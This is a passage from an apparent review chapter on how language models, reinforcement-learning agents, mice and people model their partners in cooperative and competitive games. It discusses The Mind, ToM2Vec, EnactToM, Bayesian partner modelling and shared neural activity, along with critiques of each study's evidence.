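Partners can also create conventions during a game. If an odd hint works, both players may take it to mean the same thing next time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that off-belief learning doesn't capture this. Adding more levels wouldn't help, because each level fixes its interpretation of past actions before the game starts. The nested agent does adapt to its partner between episodes, but it hasn't trained with partners at level 2 or above, such as a person who expects it to lead and tries to steer its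 choice.

Some human adaptation may involve no nested reasoning. A cook who repeats whichever salad worked last time will often look as if they had considered what the agent expects. Biswas and colleagues accept that people may adapt this way, and adults sometimes fail to use what they know about another person's view even when it matters. If the same person follows a habit on one turn and thinks two steps ahead on the next, no single level of reasoning will describe their play.

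## The Mind and ToM2Vec: language models as partners

Agents for Overcooked and Hanabi usually learn to cooperate by playing one game repeatedly. Language models learn mainly from text, much of which describes what people want, believe and plan, so they bring some knowledge of minds to a game they have never played. Unlike an Overcooked agent, they can also answer questions about a partner, which lets researchers compare their answers with their actions. Language models often fail to act on what they report about their partners.

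### Reading a partner's silence

In the cooperative card game The Mind, the only signal is when a partner acts. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) had 150 people and two kinds of AI system play a two-player version with simulated partners. The cards run from 1 to 100. Each player gets one card on level 1, two on level 2, and so on up to level 10, with a fresh deck for each level. The players have to put all their cards down in ascending order, but they take no turns and can't talk or gesture. Each player knows their own hand, the cards on the pile and how many cards the partner has left. Putting down the 52 while the partner still holds the 38 counts as an error, and the game then plays the 38 automatically.

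Silence is informative because a partner with a low card would probably have played it already. The simulated partners use this information to different degrees. A random partner ignores it and has a 50% chance of playing in each second. A linear partner waits in proportion to the gap between its lowest card, $a$, and the last card played, $c$:

$$t=\tau(a-c)$$

The tempo, $\tau$, was 0.5 seconds per card number, so a linear partner holding the 30 at the start of a level waits 15 seconds to play it. Two linear players with the same tempo never make an error. But if one of them has a tempo of 1 second, it will wait 20 seconds to play the 20, and the other will have wrongly played the 30 after 15.

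A Bayesian partner treats the silence as evidence. It assumes that a player whose lowest card is $k$ will still be waiting after $t$ seconds with probability

$$P(T>t\mid k)=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{t}{\tau(k-c)}\right)^{\gamma}\right]$$

where $\gamma=2$ makes the player more and more likely to act as time passes. It combines this likelihood with the prior probability of each card the other player might hold, and plays once it is at least 85% sure that its own card is lower.

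Suppose each player has one card, the pile is empty and the Bayesian partner holds the 30. Of the 99 cards the other player might have, 70 are higher, so the Bayesian partner starts out 71% sure that its card is lower. After five seconds of silence it is 82% sure, and it plays after just under seven seconds, less than half as long as a linear partner would wait. It would play the 10 at once, because 90 of the other 99 cards are higher.

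In some conditions, linear and Bayesian partners also adjusted their tempo after each card. They weighted the latest observation by 0.3 and the old estimate by 0.7. For example, if the pile went from 20 to 40 after 16 seconds, the observed tempo was 0.8 and the estimate rose from 0.5 to 0.59.

This is a simpler inference than the one about the hungry student and the food trucks. Both players know the goal, and the Bayesian partner only has to infer which card the other player holds. It doesn't model what the other player thinks about its own hand.

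### How people and models played

Each person played one full game with one partner. Computer-use agents, which operate a computer using screenshots, played the same real-time game as the people. Text models got a written description of the game at each simulated second and chose whether to play or wait.

People and models generally did best with Bayesian partners. The computer-use agents could match people's accuracy but took much longer. Some text models were faster and more accurate than the most efficient human games, but their times were simulated, so the speed comparison means little.

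To find out which strategy best described each game, Yang and colleagues fitted six models: versions of the five partners' strategies and a constant-wait model, in which waiting time doesn't depend on the cards. They compared the fits using

$$\mathrm{AIC}=2K-2\log\hat L$$

where $\hat L$ is the highest probability the model can give to the player's actions and $K$ is the number of parameters adjusted to achieve it. The model with the lowest value wins.

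A Bayesian model most often fitted the larger language models best, while the random model most often fitted the smaller ones best. For people, the best model depended on the partner. Bayesian models fitted best when people played with a Bayesian partner or a linear partner that adjusted its tempo, while the constant-wait model fitted best when they played with a random partner or a linear one with a fixed tempo. Ignoring silence is sensible with a random partner, whose silence contains no information about the cards, but it wastes very good information with a linear partner, so people's flexibility did not always help them.

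People also improved during the game. Their error rate fell from 18.8% in the first third of their cards to 12.6% in the last third with linear partners that adjusted their tempo, and from 14.6% to 10.7% with Bayesian partners that did so. The partners' error rates barely changed, so the improvement came mainly from the people. GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, went from an error rate of 9.5% to 9.4% with the linear partners and from 10.0% to 7.2% with the Bayesian ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model adapted little.

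That seems right for the linear partners, but with the Bayesian partners, GPT-6 Astra cut its errors by 28% and people cut theirs by 27%. The model played only 10 games with each type of partner, compared with 30 for people, so an improvement would have been harder to detect.

The text models also faced a handicap because their prompt listed only the five most recent plays. Once a game was under way, they had no more evidence about their partner in the last third than in the first. They could estimate the partner's current tempo but could not build a picture of the partner over time, as a person can. This limit doesn't explain the results for the computer-use agents, which played through the same screen as people and also showed no significant improvement in both speed and accuracy.

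### When one model fits both people and machines

The same Bayesian model best fits the games of many people and many language models. This is evidence that they behave similarly, but it doesn't establish what internal process produces the behaviour. Yang and colleagues fitted the parameters to each game separately, so two players can both be classed as Bayesian even if their tempo and caution are quite different. The Bayesian models also had four or five adjustable parameters, compared with two or three for the linear models. A stricter penalty for extra parameters changed the best-fitting model in about a fifth of the games, mostly in favour of simpler strategies.

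Other evidence suggests that the processes differ. When the researchers asked a text model for a decision every half or quarter second instead of every second, its waiting times often changed substantially. It seemed to respond to how many times it had waited rather than how many seconds had passed. Human players aren't prompted at regular intervals, so they have no such count to rely on. Larger models were less sensitive to the change in interval, but the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra only at one-second intervals.

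Participants' own accounts don't establish what they were doing either. When asked about their strategy afterwards, 33 of the 150 participants mentioned the partner's timing and 35 said they waited longer for higher cards. Another 36 gave no answer. One participant reported pausing between cards to get the partner to slow down, which goes beyond the Bayesian model because it relies on the partner reacting.

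A better test would change something that matters only to a player who reasons about the partner's cards. For example, the experimenter could announce that the next deck has no cards between 10 and 29. A Bayesian player holding the 30 should then play almost at once, while a player who relies on the gap between the cards should wait as long as before.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also fitted the same models to people and machines, but in competitive games. They tested 251 people and 2,099 language-model agents against computer opponents, which the people believed were human. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Each participant played the employee in all 150 rounds, against an employer that took into account how its own choices would affect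 the employee's expectations.

People and GPT-5 earned similar average payoffs, at 0.545 and 0.533 per round. A model with second-order beliefs, in which players consider how their own choices will influence the opponent, fitted both best. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Sohail and colleagues also used each fitted model to simulate new choices. In simulations from the best-fitting model, people switched between working and shirking in 48% of rounds, close to the 46% for real people. The same model underestimated how often GPT-5 switched, at 43% of rounds compared with the actual 53%.

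Asking the language models to predict their opponent's choice before making their own raised DeepSeek's average payoff from 0.359 to 0.502, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more. Yet DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse. Without the prediction prompt, DeepSeek shirked in nearly 99% of rounds, which makes an employee very easy to catch. With it, DeepSeek worked in 40% of rounds and switched often. Because the predictions were so poor, the prompt may have helped mainly by making the model less repetitive.

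In the other game, rock-paper-scissors, each opponent reasoned at one of three depths. GPT-5 outscored people at every depth and did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. In the model that best fitted people's play, players keep revising their estimate of how deeply the opponent reasons. The same model fitted DeepSeek best, although DeepSeek earned less than people. A different model of layered reasoning fitted GPT-5 best.

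These results are evidence against any general claim that language models can't adapt to another player. They are weaker evidence about cooperation, since GPT-5 was trying to outguess an opponent in a game with three possible moves. A good partner often has to be predictable, which in rock-paper-scissors would help the opponent win.

### ToM2Vec: predicting a partner's hidden states

Fitting models to behaviour doesn't reveal what a language model represents about its partner. *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that directly trains an agent's latent representation of its partner. Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they act. The method trains an agent to predict, from its own observations, the internal activity that accompanies its partner's reasoning.

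During training, agent and partner are copies of the same model, Qwen3-8B. Each training step works as follows:

1. The partner writes out its reasoning about what to do next, using information that the agent may not have.
2. The program divides this reasoning into eight chunks and records the network's hidden state at the middle of each. It adds the hidden states at the start and end, which makes ten target vectors.
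3. The agent produces ten vectors of its own from its own view of the game. To make each one, the network takes its previous hidden state as its next input instead of writing a word.
4. Training changes the agent so that its vectors point in the same directions as the targets.

The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ToM}}=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(\hat z_k,z_k)$$

where $K=10$, $\hat z_k$ is a predicted vector and $z_k$ is the matching target. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The agent gets no reward for doing well in the game. When it plays, it produces its ten vectors first, then reasons and acts with those vectors as part of its input.

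Sivakumaran and colleagues argue that vectors can represent several possible partners at once, whereas a written description tends to describe only one. The loss does encourage vectors to blend possibilities. If the partner's target vector is equally likely to point in either of two perpendicular directions, an agent that picks one has an expected loss of 0.5. A vector halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so its loss is only 0.29. But a blend is useful only if the agent's later reasoning can separate the possibilities again, and the loss does not train it to do so.

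The next table compares ToM2Vec with the untrained model and with the best of several alternatives. These included prompting the model to consider the partner's point of view and training it to summarize the partner's reasoning in words.

| Task and measure | Untrained | Best alternative | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, average score | 94.7 | 98.9 | 106.7 |
| Six-party negotiation, deals reached | 62% | 68% | 71% |
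| Decrypto, wins when decoding a teammate's clues | 10.4% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| Decrypto, wins when intercepting clues | 87.4% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Hanabi, score out of 25 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| Catching an opponent together | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Escaping an opponent together | 75% | 92% | 92% |

The Overcooked results are the most convincing. ToM2Vec beat the alternatives in all three kitchens, and 16 of the 18 comparisons were statistically significant. An agent given its partner's actual intention and next action scored 117.7, so ToM2Vec achieved about half the improvement that perfect information about the partner would bring. It delivered a little over half a soup more per game than the untrained model.

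Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. The main text calls the improvement in negotiation significant, but according to the appendix, none of the five comparisons of deals reached was significant. The percentages for catching and escaping come from only 6 and 12 games. ToM2Vec's score in Hanabi is far below the roughly 21 points that even the first level of off-belief learning achieves when playing with a copy of itself.

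### What the vectors contain

In one of several tests of the vectors, Sivakumaran and colleagues asked the agents multiple-choice questions about Overcooked partners: what the partner was trying to do, what it would do next, and what it thought the agent was trying to do. ToM2Vec got 62%, 64% and 52% right, compared with 53%, 55% and 42% for the untrained model and 17% for guessing.

The last of these questions is about a belief, and few tests of Overcooked agents have covered beliefs. However, the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the partner's own answer to the same question. If the partner is another Qwen model, the two may agree partly because similar networks have similar biases in answering multiple-choice questions.

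In a kitchen version of the Sally-Anne test, with ingredients hidden in cupboards, ToM2Vec predicted where the returning player would look with 88% accuracy, compared with 74% for the untrained model. But the untrained model also reached 88% by majority vote over three attempts, which uses no partner latent.

In another experiment, the partner started halfway between the onions and the dishes. As the partner moved towards the dishes, the agent's vectors made reasoning about fetching a dish more probable and reasoning about fetching an onion less probable. A Bayesian observer would change its estimate in the same direction. This is good evidence that the vectors contain information about the partner's intentions that changes with its behaviour.

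It is less clear that the higher scores come from modelling the partner. The alternatives did not include an agent trained to predict vectors from its own reasoning. Such an agent would also get ten extra steps of computation before acting, so comparing it with ToM2Vec would show how much modelling the partner contributes.

A more basic difficulty in applying the method to people is that they have no hidden states that a program could record in the model's format. ToM2Vec needs the agent and partner to share a model during training because a cosine between two vectors is meaningful only if each position in one corresponds to the same position in the other.

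Researchers could obtain target vectors by asking people to think aloud and feeding the transcripts to the model. But these vectors would reflect how the model processes a description of someone's thoughts, and people often can't describe how they play. Many participants in The Mind gave only vague descriptions or none.

A trained agent can still play with a different kind of partner because it needs only its own view of the game. In Overcooked, ToM2Vec improved the average score with GPT-5.4 by 17.3 points and with Gemma-4, a smaller model from Google, by about 8 points. People might benefit too, but Sivakumaran and colleagues did not test this. Language models learn from similar text and may reason about a kitchen in similar ways, so success with another language model is only weak evidence of success with people.

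### Literal and functional theory of mind

*Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between literal and functional theory of mind. An agent has literal theory of mind to the extent that it can correctly predict or report what another agent thinks or will do. It has functional theory of mind if it adapts its own behaviour to that agent. For example, if a model needs to pull the same lever as its partner, and correctly predicts that the partner will pull the left lever but pulls the right-hand one itself, it has succeeded at literal theory of mind and failed at functional theory of mind.

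Riemer and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure only literal theory of mind, although the functional kind is usually what matters when agents interact. They had language models play matrix games with very simple partners. In these games, each player picks from a few options and a table gives the payoffs. Some models predicted their partners well but adapted to them poorly, and the reverse also happened. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem a knowing-doing gap.

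The distinction between reporting and acting resembles the one between a latent that contains the same information as a person's judgement and one that plays the same role. A correct answer, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model uses the information. People can also fail to act on what they know. In Keysar and colleagues' experiments, adults knew which objects the other person couldn't see and still reached for them. A gap between reporting and acting therefore doesn't by itself make a language model unlike a person. To compare them, researchers would need to know whether the gaps appear in the same situations.

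### EnactToM: acting on what a partner knows

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures both abilities in the same tasks. Two to four agents, usually three, work in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. The designers use an operator, $\mathcal K$, to specify what the agents need to know. For example, $\mathcal K_B(\phi)$ means that agent B has seen or been told the fact $\phi$, such as that a bowl is on the table. If agent C has to verify that B knows this, the requirement is $\mathcal K_C(\mathcal K_B(\phi))$. The tasks nest the operator up to three times.

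A task counts as complete if the objects end up where they should. At the end, the researchers also ask questions such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. Before accepting a task, they give every agent all the private information and discard the task if the agents still fail, which removes tasks that are too hard to carry out.

The table gives average success rates over three runs per task. The process that produced the hard tasks relied more on examples that earlier models had failed.

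| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
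| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three runs, although the models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average. These two figures use different measures. When belief questions also had to be answered correctly in all three runs, the models' scores ranged from 2.5% to 37.5%. The gap on the hard tasks is large by either measure.

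On the standard tasks, by contrast, both Gemini models scored higher on completing tasks than on answering belief questions, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. All seven models answered belief questions better in the hard set than in the standard set, so the hard set's questions were evidently easier. The hard set was built to make agents fail at acting, but the process did not make the questions correspondingly harder, so it probably exaggerates how much better models generally are at reporting beliefs than at acting. The models also predate GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may do better.

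The individual failures are more informative than the size of the gap. Juneja and colleagues traced 37 of 40 failed attempts to problems with who knew what. In one, an agent knew which cabinet was the target but named it only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent repeatedly asked a partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter. Most people would probably spot these mistakes immediately, but we don't know how often they would make similar ones with so few messages.

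### Connecting the estimate to the decision

An agent might fail to act on what it knows because it doesn't reconsider its plan at the right time. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in Overcooked and a similar cooking game. A language model chooses a task for the agent, such as washing dishes, and a simpler program carries out the individual moves. Each task takes many steps, during which the partner may switch to something else.

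Their agent, BayesBeliefAgent, keeps a probability for each task the partner might be doing and updates it from the partner's moves with Bayes' rule, much as Bayesian Delegation does. It also uses the estimate to decide when to interrupt itself. If $\hat\psi$ is the partner's most probable task, the agent calculates how probable the partner's recent actions $a_l$ would be for someone doing that task:

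$$\ell=\prod_l \pi(a_l\mid\tau_l,\hat\psi)$$

where $\tau_l$ is what the agent has observed so far. If $\ell$ falls below a threshold, and the earlier estimate was stable and confident, the agent stops what it is doing and asks the language model for a new plan. Suppose it expects each of three moves with probability 0.8 if the partner is chopping. The product is then 0.51. If the partner instead makes three moves that each had a probability of 0.1, the product is 0.001, and the agent should think again.

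Goel and colleagues compared it with ProAgent, a language-model agent that plans in a similar way but doesn't revise its beliefs during a task. Of the decisions where the agent has correctly identified its partner's task, the belief-action gap is the proportion where the agent still chooses or continues a task that doesn't fit.

| Kitchen | Partner's task identified: ProAgent | Partner's task identified: BayesBeliefAgent | Gap: ProAgent | Gap: BayesBeliefAgent |
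|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 78% | 79% | 41% | 20% |
| Ring | 71% | 71% | 38% | 28% |
| Forced Coordination | 60% | 61% | 47% | 42% |

The two agents were equally good at identifying what the partner was doing, but BayesBeliefAgent acted on it more often. In an experiment with partners that favoured plating and washing in the open kitchen, the agent scored 1,080 without the estimate, 1,190 when the language model only received it as text, 1,405 when the estimate only triggered interruptions, and 1,533 with both. Scores varied widely between games, but interruptions also helped more than the text in most of the other settings, so telling a language model what its partner is doing is apparently not enough to make it change its plan.

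An agent that asked for a new plan every ten steps also did well, scoring 1,490 with the same partners, but it made 43 requests per game, compared with two for BayesBeliefAgent. The Bayesian estimate therefore greatly reduced computation but did not clearly improve the score. TALENTS and GAMMA, which don't use a language model, still did better in most settings.

All of the partners were simulated, and human partners would test a weakness of the method. BayesBeliefAgent has no information about how its partner carries out a task, so it assumes that the partner moves as it would. People playing in real time pause, take detours and press wrong keys. An agent that expects its partner to move as efficiently as it does could wrongly infer from a hesitation that the person had changed plans, and abandon a task that still suited them.

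## Mice, artificial agents and people: comparing activity in networks and brains

ToM2Vec compares hidden states from copies of the same model. To compare two brains or two different networks, researchers can instead test whether activity in one rises and falls with activity in the other. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) has used this kind of analysis on pairs of mice and pairs of artificial agents.

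### Recording two mice at once

In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) put pairs of mice that didn't know each other in a cage. (This is a different team from the one that built CECP.) An opaque board separated the mice for 10 minutes, and then they spent 20 minutes together. Each mouse carried a miniature microscope that filmed neurons in its dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in social behaviour. The researchers had used a virus to make these neurons glow more brightly when active. In some pairs they recorded excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and in other pairs they recorded inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire.

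| | Excitatory neurons | Inhibitory neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of mice | 13 | 14 |
| Neurons recorded | 9,006 | 3,331 |
| Neurons that responded during social behaviour | 10% | 45% |
| Variance in the shared subspace | about 5% | about 30% |

While the mice were together, the average activity in their two brains rose and fell together more than chance would predict. The correlation was much lower when the board separated them. Mice from different pairs, which never met, showed no significant correlation.

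### Shared and unique subspaces

Averaging across neurons hides much of what they do, because one neuron's rise can cancel another's fall. Zhang and colleagues therefore used partial least squares correlation, which finds a weighted combination of neurons in each brain so that the two combinations vary together as strongly as possible.

Let $X$ be a table of the first mouse's activity, with a row for each of $T$ moments and a column for each neuron, and let $Y$ be the same for the second mouse. Every column is on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlations between each neuron in one mouse and each neuron in the other then form a matrix:

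$$C=\frac{1}{T}X^\top Y=W_X\,\Delta\,W_Y^\top$$

The right-hand side is a singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simpler parts. The first columns of $W_X$ and $W_Y$ contain the weights for the two combinations that covary most. Each later pair of columns contains the weights that give the most covariance while remaining at right angles to the earlier columns. The diagonal matrix $\Delta$ gives the strength of each covariance.

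Suppose we record two neurons in each mouse, one active in fights and one in grooming. The fight neurons correlate at 0.6 across the two brains, and no other cross-brain pair correlates. The method will pick out the fight neurons as the shared direction, with a strength of 0.6, and leave out the grooming neurons.

To decide which directions to keep, the researchers shifted one mouse's recording in time by 10,000 random amounts and repeated the calculation. A shift preserves each brain's rhythm but breaks the alignment between them. The directions that scored higher than 97.5% of the shifted recordings make up the shared subspace, and everything at right angles to them is the unique subspace. Both kinds of neuron had several shared directions when the mice were together and none when the board separated them. Inhibitory neurons still had the larger shared subspace when the researchers analysed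 equal numbers of each kind.

In the inhibitory neurons, 30% of the variance lay along directions that covaried with the other brain, but the partner's activity would have predicted less than 30%. In the example, if each mouse's two neurons are uncorrelated with each other, the fight neuron accounts for half of the variance in its brain, so 50% of the variance lies in the shared subspace. But because the correlation between the two mice's fight neurons is 0.6, one predicts only 36% of the other's variance, or 18% of the total variance in that brain.

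### What the shared activity contains

Mice that fight or chase each other move in related ways, so the shared activity might reflect only coordinated movement. To check, Zhang and colleagues tracked 75 features of the animals' posture and motion and separated coordinated movement from the rest. Coordinated movement made up only 9% of the variation in behaviour.

The tracked behaviour of both mice together explained about 28% of the activity in the inhibitory neurons' shared subspace. Of that explained activity, 20% came from partner behaviour that was not coordinated with the mouse's own movements. Partner behaviour had almost no effect on the unique subspace. Zhang and colleagues regard this as conclusive evidence that these neurons can encode what another animal is doing.

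That conclusion seems sound, but it applies to only a small part of the shared activity. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that the partner's uncoordinated behaviour explained roughly 6% of it, while nothing the cameras tracked explained about 72%. Some of that unexplained activity may reflect arousal or attention. Encoding what a partner is doing also requires much less than encoding what it wants or believes, because a mouse can see its partner move but would have to infer its desires and beliefs.

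Shared activity is not a sign of cooperation either, since pairs that spent more time attacking had a larger shared subspace in their inhibitory neurons. This may be because mice watch each other closely in a fight.

### The chaser and the explorer

The artificial agents also competed. On a 10 × 10 grid, an explorer earned rewards for visiting new squares and a chaser earned them for colliding with the explorer. Each agent had its own recurrent network of 256 units. The network received the agent's position and, if the other agent was within a 7 × 7 window, that agent's position. Zhang and colleagues trained ten pairs from different random starting points. For comparison, they trained "non-social" agents that earned nothing for collisions and couldn't see each other.

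Both agents moved at random at first. With training, the chasers learned to follow the explorers and keep them in view, and a classifier could detect from an agent's network whether its partner was approaching or escaping. The trained social agents also had significantly more shared directions than the non-social ones. Shared directions also appeared in three other environments, including one that rewarded both agents for interacting.

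When Zhang and colleagues let the non-social agents see each other, the agents still had almost no shared directions. They conclude that shared activity comes mainly from the social interaction, not from shared input. Mon-Williams and colleagues similarly found that agents keep a record of their partner only when it affects what they should do.

However, the result doesn't fully rule out shared input as the source of the shared activity. When the chaser and explorer are close, both networks receive the same two positions, one labelled "self" and the other "partner". A non-social agent doesn't need its partner's position, and training penalised large weights, so that input probably had little effect on its network after training. The social agents' networks had to use it. Shared input may therefore produce much of the shared activity in any network that uses it. Running untrained networks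 along the social agents' recorded paths, as Wijmans and colleagues did in their navigation study, would show how much activity two networks share just from receiving related inputs.

### Removing the shared directions

An experimenter can't easily delete a pattern spread across hundreds of neurons in a living mouse, but in an artificial network this takes one line of algebra. If the columns of $P$ are the chaser's ten strongest shared directions and $h$ is its hidden state, then

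$$h'=(I-PP^\top)\,h$$

is the same hidden state without any activity along those directions. The chaser then chose its actions from $h'$ instead of $h$.

These chasers collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less and stayed further away. As a control, Zhang and colleagues removed 25 random directions that accounted for about as much variance and did not overlap with the shared ones. This did not significantly reduce social behaviour.

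This is a causal intervention, which the probe studies of Overcooked agents lack, and it shows that the chaser's pursuit depends on activity along these directions. It is less informative about what that activity represents. The chaser needs information about the explorer's position, and any such information will tend to covary with activity in the explorer's own network. Removing it leaves the chaser less able to locate the explorer, so it would chase badly whether it had a model of the explorer or only a position to head for.

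A more demanding test would change the activity instead of deleting it. If an experimenter changed the hidden state to represent the explorer as on the left, the chaser should turn left. Bush and colleagues obtained this kind of specific result with their Sokoban agent.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the more information about the explorer a chaser had in the part of its network that controls its actions, the more often it collided with the explorer. But a chaser that stays close also has more chances to see the explorer, so good chasing may produce the information as well as result from it.

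### Cooperating within three-quarters of a second

The UCLA group's next study, *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), used a cooperative task. Two mice on either side of a transparent, perforated divider each had to poke their nose into a port. If they poked within a set time of each other, both got water; otherwise neither did. The researchers reduced the time from 3 seconds to 1.5 and then to 0.75. After training, 76% of the 38 pairs coordinated better than chance.

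The mice learned to approach the partner's side, wait at the port if they arrived first, and touch noses through the divider just before poking. Three control conditions help explain their success:

- With an opaque divider, coordination fell and waiting almost disappeared, so the mice needed information from their partner.
- When each mouse got water for poking alone, their timing matched no better than chance. Being side by side was therefore not enough.
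- When one mouse got water for poking alone and the other only for poking in time with it, the second mouse also did no better than chance.

Jiang and colleagues take the third result as evidence that mice in the main task weren't merely copying each other. The result also suggests a limit on what a mouse can do with information about its partner. The second mouse could see its neighbour and had good reason to predict when it would poke, but it could not do all the adjusting itself. A fictitious co-play agent has to do all the adjusting when it trains, because its partners are frozen.

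The researchers recorded 12,798 neurons from 17 pairs of mice in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in social decisions. From this activity, a classifier could distinguish a mouse that was correctly holding back from one that was about to poke too early. The activity also strongly represented the partner's location, especially when the mouse had to decide whether to poke. Silencing the region reduced cooperation. This is causal evidence from the animals, but silencing affects everything the region does, not just its representation of the partner.

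Mice with stronger signals for successful pokes and for the three social behaviours cooperated better. These signals explained between 16% and 26% of the differences in performance. However, the 34 mice worked in pairs that succeeded or failed together, so their results were not independent.

Jiang and colleagues then trained pairs of recurrent agents on a similar task, and these agents also learned to pause when their partner was far away. Their networks developed units that signalled "hold" or "proceed", and disrupting these units impaired cooperation. *Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation on agents trained on the same task, reports that silencing units linked to waiting had a different effect on behaviour from silencing units linked to starting to move. These interventions are more specific than removing ten shared directions at once, because the experimenter knows beforehand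 which decision each set of units should affect.

In UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*, the study's senior author, Weizhe Hong, says the parallels between mice and AI agents suggest computational principles common to biological and artificial intelligence. A simpler explanation is that the task leaves few alternatives. If two players must act at the same moment, the one that arrives early has to wait, and to wait sensibly it has to know where the other is. Any system that solves the task will probably have some way to represent its partner's position and to switch between waiting and acting. The parallel would be more surprising if mice and agents also made the same mistakes or shared a habit that the task did not require.

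### Leaders and followers

A partner's location can matter differently to each member of a team. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Social Representations in the Prefrontal Cortex for Cooperative Behavior*, had pairs of mice forage together, and the mice settled into stable leader and follower roles. Disrupting the medial prefrontal cortex impaired cooperation, particularly when done in followers, and changed how much weight the animals gave to their own cues and their partner's. *Asymmetric prefrontal representations for leader–follower dynamics* (2026), which appears to be the version published in *Nature*, reports the same main findings about roles and brain activity.

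Activity in this region encoded a "social value map", which represents the value of each position the partner could occupy relative to the mouse. The map differed between leaders and followers. It is closer to a useful partner latent than a record of position alone would be, because it links the partner's position to what the mouse stands to gain.

Cheng and colleagues also used inverse reinforcement learning, a method similar to Baker and colleagues' inverse planning, to infer the values behind the animals' choices. They could decode these values from prefrontal activity. But the researchers made this inference, and the values guided the mouse's own decisions. This doesn't show that the mouse worked out what its partner valued, which theory of mind would require.

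The dissertation takes an idea from mice back to artificial agents. Its final agent sees the world from its own position and has two attention heads, parts of a network that select which input to use. Without instruction, one head came to focus on the partner and the other on the surroundings, and the agent generalised better to new social situations than agents with a single head. Leroy-Stone and the designers of CECP both suggest separating partner from environment in this way. The better generalisation supports the design, but it doesn't show that the partner-focused head represents anything beyond the partner's visible behaviour.

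### Why shared activity is weak evidence of mind-reading

Suppose activity in one brain is $x=as+e_1$ and activity in another is $y=bs+e_2$, where $s$ is something that affects both, such as a loud noise, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are unrelated noise. Then

$$\mathrm{cov}(x,y)=ab\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$$

The covariance is positive if both brains respond to $s$ in the same direction, even if neither contains any information about the other. Two people watching the same football match in separate houses could have strongly shared activity without knowing about each other.

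The measure can also miss a real partner model, because partial least squares correlation detects only activity that changes over time. In Mon-Williams and colleagues' study, each partner keeps the same speed for a whole episode. If an agent had a perfect and steady record of that speed, the record would have no variance and would contribute nothing to the shared subspace. The measure would also miss a person's correct belief, held throughout a game, that her partner has misread the recipe.

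In the two UCLA studies, the researchers compared one mouse with another and one agent with another, then observed that the two sets of results looked similar. They did not test whether a mouse and an agent in the same situation represent their partners in similar ways. Representational similarity analysis could test this.

The same caution applies to language models. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models* that models' internal activity synchronises during simulated social interactions, and that the degree of synchrony correlates strongly with the models' social performance. They present synchrony as a new way to study whether language models have "social minds". But two models in a conversation read much of the same text, which is an unusually strong form of shared input. Synchrony might also accompany a good conversation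 because both models stay on the same subject.

### Imaging people as they infer intentions

Research on people often starts from an explicit model of what someone might be inferring. Researchers fit the model to a person's choices, calculate its hidden quantities for each round, and look for brain regions whose activity rises and falls with those quantities. This gives the brain signal a definite interpretation, which a shared subspace doesn't have.

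In *Neurocomputational mechanisms involved in adaptation to fluctuating intentions of others* (2024), Philippe, Janet and colleagues scanned 31 people who believed they were playing a card game with another person. In each round, the participant chose one of two cards and won if the other player chose the same one. The other player was really an algorithm that switched without warning between trying to match the participant's choice and trying not to.

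The model that best explained people's choices has two "experts", one that assumes the other player is cooperating and one that assumes competition. Each learns from the results of earlier rounds, allows for the effect of the participant's own choices on the other player, and gives a value to choosing a particular card. A controller combines them:

$$V=p\,V_{\text{coop}}+(1-p)\,V_{\text{comp}}$$

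where $p$ is the estimated probability that the other player is cooperating. It is higher when the cooperative expert has the stronger preference. If the cooperative expert values the red king at 0.6, the competitive expert values it at −0.2, and $p$ is 0.7, the combined value is 0.36.

This model outperformed models based on simple habits, ordinary reward learning or a constant intention, as well as a Bayesian model with the same two experts. So people seem to have tracked the other player's intentions using a rule simpler than full Bayesian inference. This fits the suspicion that Bayesian theory of mind describes considered judgements better than decisions made during play. But the intentions had only a modest effect. A sign of cooperation in the previous round made people about 5 percentage points more likely to stay with the same card, compared with about 16 points for having won that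 round.

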